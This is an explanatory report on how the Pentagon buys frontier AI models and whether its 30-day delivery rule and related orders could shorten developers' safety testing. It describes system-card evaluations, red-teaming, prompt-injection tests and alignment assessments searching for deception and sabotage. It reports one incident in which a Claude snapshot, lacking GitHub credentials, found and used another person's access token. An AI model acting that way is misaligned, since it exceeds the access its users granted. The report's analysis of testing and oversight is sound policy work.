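# Defence procurement of frontier AI models and the time developers have for safety testing

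## What is tested before an AI model is released, and how does a military buy one?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Developers build them mostly for the public market, but armed forces buy them too. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) uses them in intelligence and command software, and for travel forms and logistics paperwork.

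Developers test a frontier model before they release it, and the Pentagon runs its own checks before its personnel may use it. Both take time, and military buyers now choose suppliers partly by how quickly they deliver the newest version. Whether this pressure reduces safety testing depends on which tests a given deadline affects.

### From training to public release

Before releasing a model, a developer and outsiders it chooses test it for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. This testing is called pre-deployment safety evaluation. Developers report the tests and results in a system card, which they publish with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, is a convenient example because it is more than 200 pages long and sets out the release decision stage by stage.

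Testing starts well before training ends. Anthropic saves copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, during training. The Opus 4.6 snapshots it tested included some that had gone through broad safety training and some "helpful-only" versions, which had no safeguards or training against harm. Testers need the helpful-only versions because they learn little about what a model knows about a subject such as anthrax if it refuses to discuss it. Anthropic tested the release candidate, the version meant for the public, last.

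Some snapshots did better on weapons questions, others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot had reached in its assessment. This is the cautious choice, but it means that many of the dangerous-capability scores in the card come from a slightly different model than the one customers use. Most of the other results come from the final version.

Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model could help someone cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic ran them in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, set the relevant thresholds for weapons and AI research but no formal threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can substantially help a state programme with moderate resources,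 and the research threshold if it can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Most of these are "rule-out" tests. If the model scores below a set mark, the company can conclude that the model lacks the ability being tested. A higher score doesn't prove that the model has the ability, only that the test can no longer rule it out, so the company has to turn to slower kinds of evidence.

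Most of the automated biology tests for the higher threshold were too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on uplift trials and red-teaming by experts. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave; here, experts probed how far it would take them towards a biological weapon. In one trial, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, though the experts did not broadly rate any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. To judge the model's ability to do AI research, the company relied on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague.

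Uplift trials and expert red-teaming take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. It then compared automated test scores to check that this snapshot and the released model had similar dangerous abilities. The most important evidence on biology therefore came from the earlier snapshot rather than the released model.

Any such score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through better prompts, tools and more attempts. Anthropic's testers connected Opus 4.6 to search and research tools, rewrote prompts after reading its failures, and switched to helpful-only versions when refusals interfered with the tests. In the cyber tests, they counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 30 tries. The gains from elicitation can be large. On one AI research task, an experimental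 software setup more than doubled the standard setup's result. A tester can always try another prompt or build another tool, so a low score may mean only that the testers stopped early.

An alignment assessment looks at what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic searched for hidden goals, deception, and willingness to sabotage safeguards or go along with misuse. An older Claude model conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations of the new one. Staff reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings and collected complaints from colleagues already using snapshots of it for everyday engineering. In one case, an employee had asked the model to submit a code change to GitHub, where it had no login, and the model found another person's access token on an internal system and used it.

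Safeguard tests check the model's protections. They measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, including ones that build up over a long conversation, and whether it also refuses harmless ones. They also check whether text planted in a web page can hijack the model while it works for a user. Testers have to run these tests with the protections on, whereas they often get the best measure of dangerous ability with the protections off.

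Organisations outside the developer, known as third-party evaluators, repeat or extend some of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days looking for signs that an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and later confirmed that its findings appeared representative of the final model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week for cyber tests. Anthropic ran no tests of its own for nuclear and radiological risks and relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

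OpenAI follows a similar process. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that outside assessors received early snapshots and final launch candidates of the two models, which OpenAI released in April 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested the earlier snapshots for 15 days. All these outside assessors rely on developers to decide whether they can access an unreleased model, and for how long.

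At Anthropic, specialist teams for biology, cyber and AI research wrote up their findings in a capabilities report, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents and decided that the model required AI Safety Level 3, the second-strictest tier the company's tests considered. They released the model on that basis. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and placed both models below the company's "High" risk level in every category it tracks. Outside evaluators have no vote in either company's account of the process.

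Readers of a system card see the tests only after the developer has decided to release the model. The developer can still be frank about how the testing went. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in its Opus 4.6 card that staff under time pressure used the model to debug the software for evaluating it. Some material comes out even later, such as the separate report on sabotage risk that Anthropic planned to publish shortly after the launch.

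### From contract to military user

Opus 4.6 can't serve as an example of how a military buys a model, because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over the company's insistence on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work on Anthropic's models to other suppliers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for the US military, did go through both pre-release testing and military procurement.

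The buyer was the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), whose job is to spread data analysis and AI through the department. In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense put it under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name follows a presidential order on terminology and that the office's existing programmes and partnerships continue.

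In July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each award, so it is a poor guide to what the Pentagon has bought.

The Pentagon often buys new technology through prototype agreements. Section 4022 of Title 10, the part of US law that covers the armed forces, lets designated officials pay for prototype projects; PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022* gives pilots, proofs of concept and demonstrations as examples. If a prototype succeeds, a follow-on production contract can pay for making or sustaining it. These deals, which lawyers call "other transactions", are exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules, so officials can sign them faster. The CDAO did not state the legal form of its four awards when it announced them. It said only that it had used its own purchasing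 authority and that this showed the department could buy at "the speed of emerging technology".

After a contract is signed, the model still has to be deployed before military users can access it. Some models reach them inside another company's product, such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence software. Others are available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, which opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Suppliers, security levels and deployment methods vary between settings, so the process described next is the one for GenAI.mil.

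First someone has to prepare a government variant, which is a version of the model with training, safeguards or hosting changed for government users. Pentagon officials told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil runs in an environment separate from the commercial model and has extra security functions (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI describes safeguards "at the model and platform level", support for all lawful uses, and data that stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public models.

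How much of the earlier testing still applies to a variant depends on what changed. If a developer moves the same model to different servers, its dangerous abilities stay the same. If the developer makes the model refuse fewer requests, the old capability scores may still hold, but the old safeguard results don't apply to the new version. If the developer trains the model further, both sets of results need to be checked before they are reused. Anthropic ran such a check on two snapshots of one model before relying on the older snapshot's results, and a variant with new training would seem to need at least as much checking.

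The Pentagon also has to approve the cloud environment where the model runs, which it grades by "impact level" according to the sensitivity of the data the environment may hold. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT Mil has cleared Impact Level 5, the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. That level covers "controlled unclassified information", which Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) defines as sensitive material that is unclassified but needs specific safeguards. The grade concerns data protection, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

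A closely related requirement is the authorization to operate, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. The system includes the model, servers, user accounts and connections to other data, and the official who signs the authorization accepts the security risk of the whole system.

A former defence official, speaking anonymously, gave Nextgov a rare description of the work behind such approvals and called it "arduous". To build the environment, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, finds computing power, keeps track of users and their security conditions, compiles the data the model will draw on, and anticipates what people will ask of it. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and the Pentagon launched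 it on 31 August.

Test and evaluation, the military's own testing of a system before and during use, covers more than security. A logistics officer needs to know how often the tool gets a summary of a supply report wrong and whether tired staff will notice. Nextgov reports months of security testing for ChatGPT Mil but describes no trials of its accuracy or of whether staff catch its errors, so it is unclear how much of this testing the Pentagon did.

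The last step is fielding, which means giving the system to military users. The Department of War announced ChatGPT Mil, for example, as a tool built to support more than 3 million personnel in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

### Three test periods

A model can go through three separate periods of testing before it reaches a military user, with different people in charge of each.

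| Test period | Who tests | What they test | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | The developer and third-party evaluators | Snapshots and the release candidate | Could the model help cause a catastrophe, does it misbehave, and do its safeguards hold? |
| On a government variant | The developer, with any outsiders it invites | The version with altered training, safeguards or hosting | What did the changes do, and which earlier results still apply? |
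| Before fielding | The military | The whole system on its own network | Is it secure, and does it do the job for these users? |

The periods can overlap. A developer can start on a variant before the public version is out, and the military can prepare its network while the developer is still testing. Not every model goes through all of the periods with equal care. If only the hosting changes, the second period may involve very little work.

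A deadline can shorten one period without affecting the others. The Pentagon's 30-day rule is a January 2026 criterion that vendors enable their latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. The 30 days begin after the first period has ended, so the rule directly limits the time for the variant and for the military's own checks. A fixed launch date for GenAI.mil could likewise shorten the National Security Agency's probing by a month without removing any of OpenAI's tests. But if a developer promised the military a new model by a set date before the public version was ready, the deadline could shorten the first period, and slow work such as uplift trials and expert red-teaming would be the hardest to fit in.

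## What deadlines and selection criteria do military buyers set?

The 30-day rule comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026. Hegseth named two "primary" criteria for choosing models, set about ten deadlines and created a board to remove rules that slow adoption. On 5 June, President Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and specifies when officials should end contracts with AI companies.

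### The 30-day rule

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the "latest models" can be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

Some accounts make the rule stricter than it is. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a mandate that the newest models reach warfighters within 30 days. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) describes the rule more accurately, as a requirement that the CDAO make sure vendors can deploy that fast. Hegseth gave the order to his own officials, who apply it to vendors when they choose suppliers. A vendor that takes 45 days does not violate the memo, but it may breach its contract if the contract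 repeats the deadline, and it may lose the next competition to a faster rival.

Hegseth left important terms undefined. He did not explain how much weight a "primary" criterion carries against price or quality, or whether "latest models" includes every minor update. "Deployed" could mean available on one unclassified portal or on every classified network. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to offer models at all classification levels, which suggests the second meaning. If a developer offers a model only to selected customers, there is no public release date from which to count the deadline.

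A vendor whose cloud the Pentagon has already approved could meet the rule with little extra work if the rule is read as loosely as possible. Under the strictest reading, the vendor would probably have to prepare for several secure networks before the public launch, while it is still testing the model.

### Speed metrics, demonstrations and waivers

The memo also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. A third, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project has a single leader, who shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and the research and engineering chief. The intended users had to demonstrate a first version within six months, by 9 July 2026. Every service, combatant command and defence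 agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

Hegseth told the CDAO to measure these projects by "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time and to include the figures in the monthly reports. The office also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Separate metrics track how much people use a system and what it does for their mission. These are meant to be the main basis for deciding which tools the Pentagon gives more money and which it drops.

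The CDAO could count the damage from a model's mistakes as part of "mission impact", but Hegseth did not ask for error rates or safety results, and speed is much easier to report each month. A project leader with a demonstration due in July has an obvious reason to press a vendor for a date.

Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the research and engineering chief. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules that no act of Congress demands, such as the Pentagon's own. His list of blockers includes authorizations to operate, contracting, data sharing, and "test and evaluation and certification". He also wanted faster "reciprocity", in which one part of the military accepts a security approval granted by another. He wrote that officials should weigh the risks involved "as if we were at war".

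*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, objects that this turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". The board has some merit, because often no one is responsible for slow approvals, and a board at least makes an identifiable group of officials responsible for each waiver. But the memo does not require waivers to be published or explained, so outsiders have no assured way to find out which tests the board has waived.

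The board can waive only the government's own requirements, such as a Pentagon accuracy trial, and not the steps in Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety policy. Any pressure on the tests a developer runs before public release therefore has to come through the contract or the developer's wish to win one.

### What the "objectivity" benchmarks measure

The second primary criterion is "model objectivity". Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish benchmarks for it. The order appears in a passage against diversity, equity and inclusion. He was concerned about what he called ideological "tuning", meaning training that keeps a model from giving "objectively truthful responses to user prompts".

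The CDAO does not appear to have published these benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check what they measure. *Governance as a "Blocker"* calls the criterion undefined. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs accurate facts but asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". An analyst's estimate of what a rival general will do next cannot be scored against a known correct answer.

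The available evidence on how the Pentagon applies the idea comes from a parallel set of orders. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then required contract terms to that effect in every new solicitation for a language model. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reported that John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent out templates for including these terms on 20 October 2026.

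Buying offices use the templates to decide what to ask for, tell vendors which documents to submit, and draft the final contract. Compliance is mandatory, but each office can adapt the language to the risk of its purchase. As Harper describes the templates, vendors are asked for paperwork but do not have to reach a set test score. The guidance allows the amount of information to vary, since a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer does.

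An objectivity benchmark that measured factual accuracy could still be useful, for example to a logistics officer. But it would overlap very little with a developer's pre-deployment safety evaluation, and a vendor gets no credit under either of the two primary criteria for doing that evaluation well.

### Capability and safety benchmarks in solicitations

A Pentagon solicitation from March 2026 does include broader benchmarks, but it sought a testing tool, not a model. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that can run the same tests on any vendor's system. DefenseScoop (2026) called the programme MYSTIC DEPOT.

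The agencies wanted to assess new models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). The harness has to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, because a model that scores well by itself may still make a team slower or more careless. It must also simulate failing networks and operational stress, and automatically attack models with hostile prompts. It has to establish what counts as a good score too, which suggests that the agencies had not yet agreed on a pass mark. Companies had 13 days to respond.

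A working harness would suit a buyer with a 30-day target, since automated tests can start as soon as a model arrives. But the announcement gives no minimum score for selling a model to the Pentagon.

Outside researchers describe a similar gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that only about 2% of the benchmark studies on a large preprint site dealt with defence, and most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The CDAO has published detailed testing guidelines, but CSIS found that they lack an active repository of benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes standard safety thresholds in Pentagon procurement, which suggests that such thresholds are not yet routine. Individual contracts may still contain them, since the Pentagon does not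 publish every solicitation, especially for classified work.

Civilian buyers came closer to an explicit safety criterion. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause that would let the government benchmark a contractor's AI for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, without revealing its methods. The government could also suspend use of a system or end the contract, but Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) describes those penalties as tied to the "Unbiased AI Principles". A model could apparently perform poorly on safety without triggering the penalties.

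### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's memo also covers usage policies, in which developers list forbidden uses of their models. He wanted models without any policy restrictions that "may limit lawful military applications", and he told the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026.

LexBlog noted early on that the Pentagon had not released the wording, and it apparently still has not. The demand itself is well known from the dispute with Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon demanded use of the company's model for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic asked for exceptions, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk". Officials usually apply that label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic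 challenged the designation and lost, Croxton (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. OpenAI, by contrast, advertises support for all lawful uses in ChatGPT Mil.

The civilian government has moved in the opposite direction. In June the General Services Administration issued a new draft of its proposed AI contract clause that omits the broad licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

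A lawful-use term can add to the testing that a model needs, even though it changes only what the customer may do with the model. A model that refuses questions about explosives may also refuse a bomb-disposal officer, and the military may then ask for a government variant that answers. That variant needs its own safeguard tests. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the lawful-use language also shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. If so, the Pentagon has more reason to run its own tests, but the same memo lets a board waive them.

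### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) replaced a Biden-era directive on AI in national security. In it, Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and fostered dependence on single vendors. He ordered agencies to give their national security staff broad access to the leading frontier models "without delay". He gave the defense secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they could quickly bring in top models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use.

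The memorandum says "without delay" but sets no 30-day deadline for deploying a model. Its only mention of 30 days is the time an agency head has to report to the White House after granting an exception to the rule on ending contracts. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) wrongly places a 30-day provision on government access before release in the memorandum. The mistake probably comes from an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier, on 2 June. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* correctly attributes a 30-day review window to that order. The difference matters for testing because a window before release overlaps with the developer's own evaluation, while Hegseth's 30 days come after it.

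The contract provisions are stronger than those in Hegseth's memo. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable precaution for the military, since a commander can't plan around a tool that its supplier may switch off. But a developer who finds a dangerous flaw after delivery may need permission to fix it. Faults are simpler to deal with before delivery, so the provisions make testing time before delivery more valuable.

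Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed its obligations, or for convenience, which lets the government end a contract for its own reasons. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. Breaking Defense interpreted the provision as aimed at Anthropic, and the exception as allowing the National Security Agency to keep using the company's Claude Mythos model.

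It is unclear whether an agency could use this provision against a developer that is merely slow, because the text supports either side. The policies that count under it include the instruction to provide models "without delay", but Trump addressed that instruction to agencies, not vendors. An impatient official might see a vendor as uncooperative if it repeatedly held back new versions for more testing. The vendor could answer that the same section of the memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The provision is therefore a weaker source of time pressure than Hegseth's purchasing criterion, which explicitly mentions speed.

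The main dates in the two documents are these:

| Task | Who is responsible | Time limit | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the latest models deployable | CDAO, with vendors | 30 days from public release | Recurs with each model |
| Objectivity benchmarks | CDAO | 90 days | 9 April 2026 |
| "Any lawful use" contract language | Pentagon acquisition chief | 180 days | 8 July 2026 |
| First demonstrations of the seven projects | Project leaders | Six months | 9 July 2026 |
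| New version of the directive on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary | 90 days | 3 September 2026 |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget office | 90 days | 3 September 2026 |
| Faster procurement of frontier models | Defense secretary and intelligence agencies | 120 days | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard testing methods | Defense secretary, through the National Security Agency, and director of national intelligence | 120 days | 3 October 2026 |

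The first four rows come from Hegseth's memo and the rest from Memorandum 11. All the fixed dates had passed by December 2026, and there is little public sign of what the 90- and 120-day tasks in Memorandum 11 produced. This silence is only weak evidence that officials missed the deadlines, because agencies may keep testing methods classified and can change a purchasing procedure without announcing it. Tenaglia's October guidance came 17 days after the 120-day limit, but it is probably not the new procurement process, because he tied it to the 2025 orders on neutrality.

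### The officials' case for speed

Hegseth argues that private companies now make the fastest progress in AI. In his view, the United States has the leading developers, vast private investment and two decades of combat data, but wastes that advantage if its forces use last year's models. GovCIO Media quotes Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, making the same complaint: the Pentagon "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". Forecast International notes that the memo is the third strategy of its kind in four years. If general calls to hurry did not work, it makes sense to make speed a purchasing criterion, which vendors and officials have to pay attention to.

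Delay can also do harm. While the Pentagon checks a new model, its staff keep working with an older one or with none. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If the new version makes fewer mistakes, each extra month of review keeps the worse one in use. Trump also claimed that, in combat, AI can enable precise operations that spare civilians. Some failures appear only when people use a system for real work, so Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years".

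The 30-day rule is easier to defend than the language around it. It starts when a developer has already judged its model fit for public release. By then students, companies and quite possibly foreign intelligence officers can use the model, and keeping it from American analysts for another six months wouldn't change that. The analysts want it, too. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). The Pentagon's top AI officer argued that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" in response to calls for a slowdown in AI development.

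The most disputed sentence in Hegseth's memo is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he told the military to accept models that sometimes don't. He may instead have meant agreement, in which case imperfect alignment would mean offices moving ahead before everyone has agreed. He used forms of the word in that sense twice more in the memo, for actions "aligned with" a White House plan and for policy guidance that "aligns with" his directives. He did not define the term, so vendors and programme managers have only the sentence itself to work from.

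On either reading he did not estimate the two risks he was comparing. The argument from competition depends on how quickly rivals field new models, and neither Hegseth nor Trump gave a figure. Trump wrote that competitors deploy AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but not how quickly they deploy it. The two documents therefore do not show whether a 30-day target is fast or ordinary compared with practice in China, Israel, Britain or the rest of NATO.

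Newer models may well be more robust on average, but a buyer needs to know how robust the particular model on offer is. A new version can fix old faults and introduce unfamiliar ones, and finding the new faults takes some of the time that the rule is meant to save.

Whether delay is worse than error also depends on what the model is used for. If a new model makes a mistake in a travel claim, someone can correct it in an afternoon, so for office work Hegseth is probably right that waiting does more harm than the occasional error. A wrong answer during a strike may be impossible to correct, yet his memo applies the same 30-day criterion to both uses.

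## How could a buyer's deadline shorten or narrow a developer's testing?

The Pentagon's 30-day deadline runs from public release, so a developer that wants three more months of testing can delay the release by three months without breaking the rule.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that compressing evaluation to meet a 30-day mandate "undercuts its own purpose", because operators learn to distrust the model and work around it when nobody has mapped its failures. This is a good argument about tests run after public release, but not about the developer's earlier tests.

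Deadline pressure could still affect a developer's testing in at least six ways. Some would affect the public version and others only the variant. Each would leave different evidence, so an investigator with the right records could tell them apart.

### Rushed tests of a government variant

Unless a developer starts early, it has to test a government variant within the 30 days. Anthropic's Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025, shows how far a variant can differ from the public model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Claude Gov in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Most of the details come from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not dispute them.

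The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. After handing over a model, Anthropic also cannot change it, shut it down or see what military users ask it.

Anthropic can therefore keep learning about the commercial version after release, but it learns only what the Pentagon chooses to share about Claude Gov. The cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model themselves before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those evaluations. Anthropic's last chance to decide for itself how to test the variant is before delivery, so a week of testing lost then is harder to make up later.

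A deadline would cause harm here only if the variant differed enough that the earlier results did not apply, and the developer started on it too late to finish testing. A developer can avoid starting too late by building the variant alongside the public model. If it did not, the test records would show that tests of the variant began after the public release and stopped just before delivery. They would also show fewer tests than for the public version, or fewer attempts at each. Outsiders would need a separate system card for the variant to see any of this.

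### Overlapping tests of successive models

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced a programme to deploy its new Mythos model in April. By June it was selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Hegseth wants the military to keep up with this pace, and wrote in January that it must "support and sustain rapid model updates across all echelons".

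To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one because, as the district court noted, Claude models can't be patched like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model afresh.

Suppose a developer releases a model every 45 days, spends 45 days testing the public version and needs another 30 to test the military variant. Each release needs 75 days of testing, so a single team falls 30 days further behind with every model. The developer can hire a second team, skip some versions for the military, reuse old results or cut tests. Skipping a version would often be sensible, but a buyer discourages it by ranking suppliers on how quickly they deliver the "latest models".

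This problem arises only if models arrive faster than the same staff can test them. Evidence of it would be overlapping test dates, the same people assigned to both models, and results reused from an earlier version with little explanation. Reusing results does not prove haste if the developer first checks that the two versions are similar, as Anthropic did with its Opus 4.6 snapshots.

### Rivalry among approved vendors

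Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Hegseth had already told programme managers to buy systems whose parts they can replace "at commercial velocity", with interfaces that let a third party connect its own product without the main contractor's help. If models become that easy to replace, a vendor that delivers a month after its rival may already have lost its users.

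More vendors could also reduce the pressure. When the military depends on a single supplier, a late model delays everyone, and officials have good reason to press for a date. With eight suppliers, the military can use the others' models if one is late. Rivalry among them shortens testing only if the models are similar enough for a few weeks' lead to matter and the Pentagon gives work to whoever delivers first.

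Even then it would be hard to prove that the military customer was the cause, because the same companies also compete for commercial customers. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, stock analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too safe, even if the company had made the right decision. A developer that cut its tests after a rival's launch could have been worrying about either market. The evidence would be stronger if a rival announced a delivery to the Pentagon and the developer then moved up its own military delivery but kept its public launch date the same.

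### Threats to end a contract

An official who threatens to end existing work can set a deadline for the developer to comply. Hegseth did this in February 2026, when he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. That deadline concerned contract terms, not testing. A similar threat would shorten testing only if the official tied it to a delivery date and the developer believed it and valued the contract more than the remaining tests.

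The official could choose a faster supplier at renewal, which is ordinary purchasing and might never become a public dispute. That wouldn't require anything as drastic as a "supply chain risk" designation. The district court ruled against the designation, but also wrote that the Pentagon was free to select the AI vendor it wanted. A federal appeals court contradicted the ruling on the designation a few weeks later.

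Threats tend to leave good written records. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed months of emails between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. To show that a threat had cut testing, investigators would need similar emails stating a delivery date and a penalty for missing it, and files from the developer showing that managers dropped or shortened a test soon afterwards.

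### Uses that earlier tests did not cover

A deadline can also make tests less relevant without reducing the number of test days. By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy for Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The remaining bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the company had agreed to drop them, military users could have started using the same model for those tasks the next day.

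Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not safe for either purpose, based on its training and testing. Anthropic's usage policy also rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Pentagon officials cannot work out how often Claude will misidentify a target from knowledge of the mission alone, though they may reply that they know their missions better than a software company does. Amodei deferred to them on how to run operations.

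Agencies also have good reasons to want looser safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work.

Gaps like these can appear without any deadline. A deadline is the cause only if someone intended to test the new use and ran out of time. An investigator could find the gaps by comparing the uses that a contract permits with the tests in a system card. To show that a deadline caused one, the investigator would need a test plan with an item that the developer dropped as the date approached.

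### Secrecy and outside evaluators

Anyone who tests a model on a classified network needs a security clearance. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a small nonprofit with no clearance could not get one within a 30-day deadline. Independent groups such as METR would probably lose access first, because government testers such as the National Nuclear Security Administration already handle classified information.

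Officials keep some of the rules secret too. Trump ordered a classified annex to Memorandum 11, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported in August that companies were also proposing ideas to keep federal contracts coming. The secret measures may be strict, but outsiders can't compare them with the published ones.

Secrecy matters most when the developer has retrained the variant or loosened its safeguards, because outside tests of the public version then reveal much less about it. Someone with clearance has to test the variant instead.

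A system card that lists outside testers for the public version but none for the government variant would be a warning sign. It wouldn't prove that outside testing was skipped, because a cleared evaluator may have tested the variant and be unable to say so. Congress, an inspector general or a court would have to find out. Much of the public detail about Claude Gov's monitoring, for example, comes from a lawsuit about a different issue.

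### An illustrative model of when to stop testing

A deadline can make delay more expensive or rule it out. A simple mathematical model shows how different these two effects are. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real developer.

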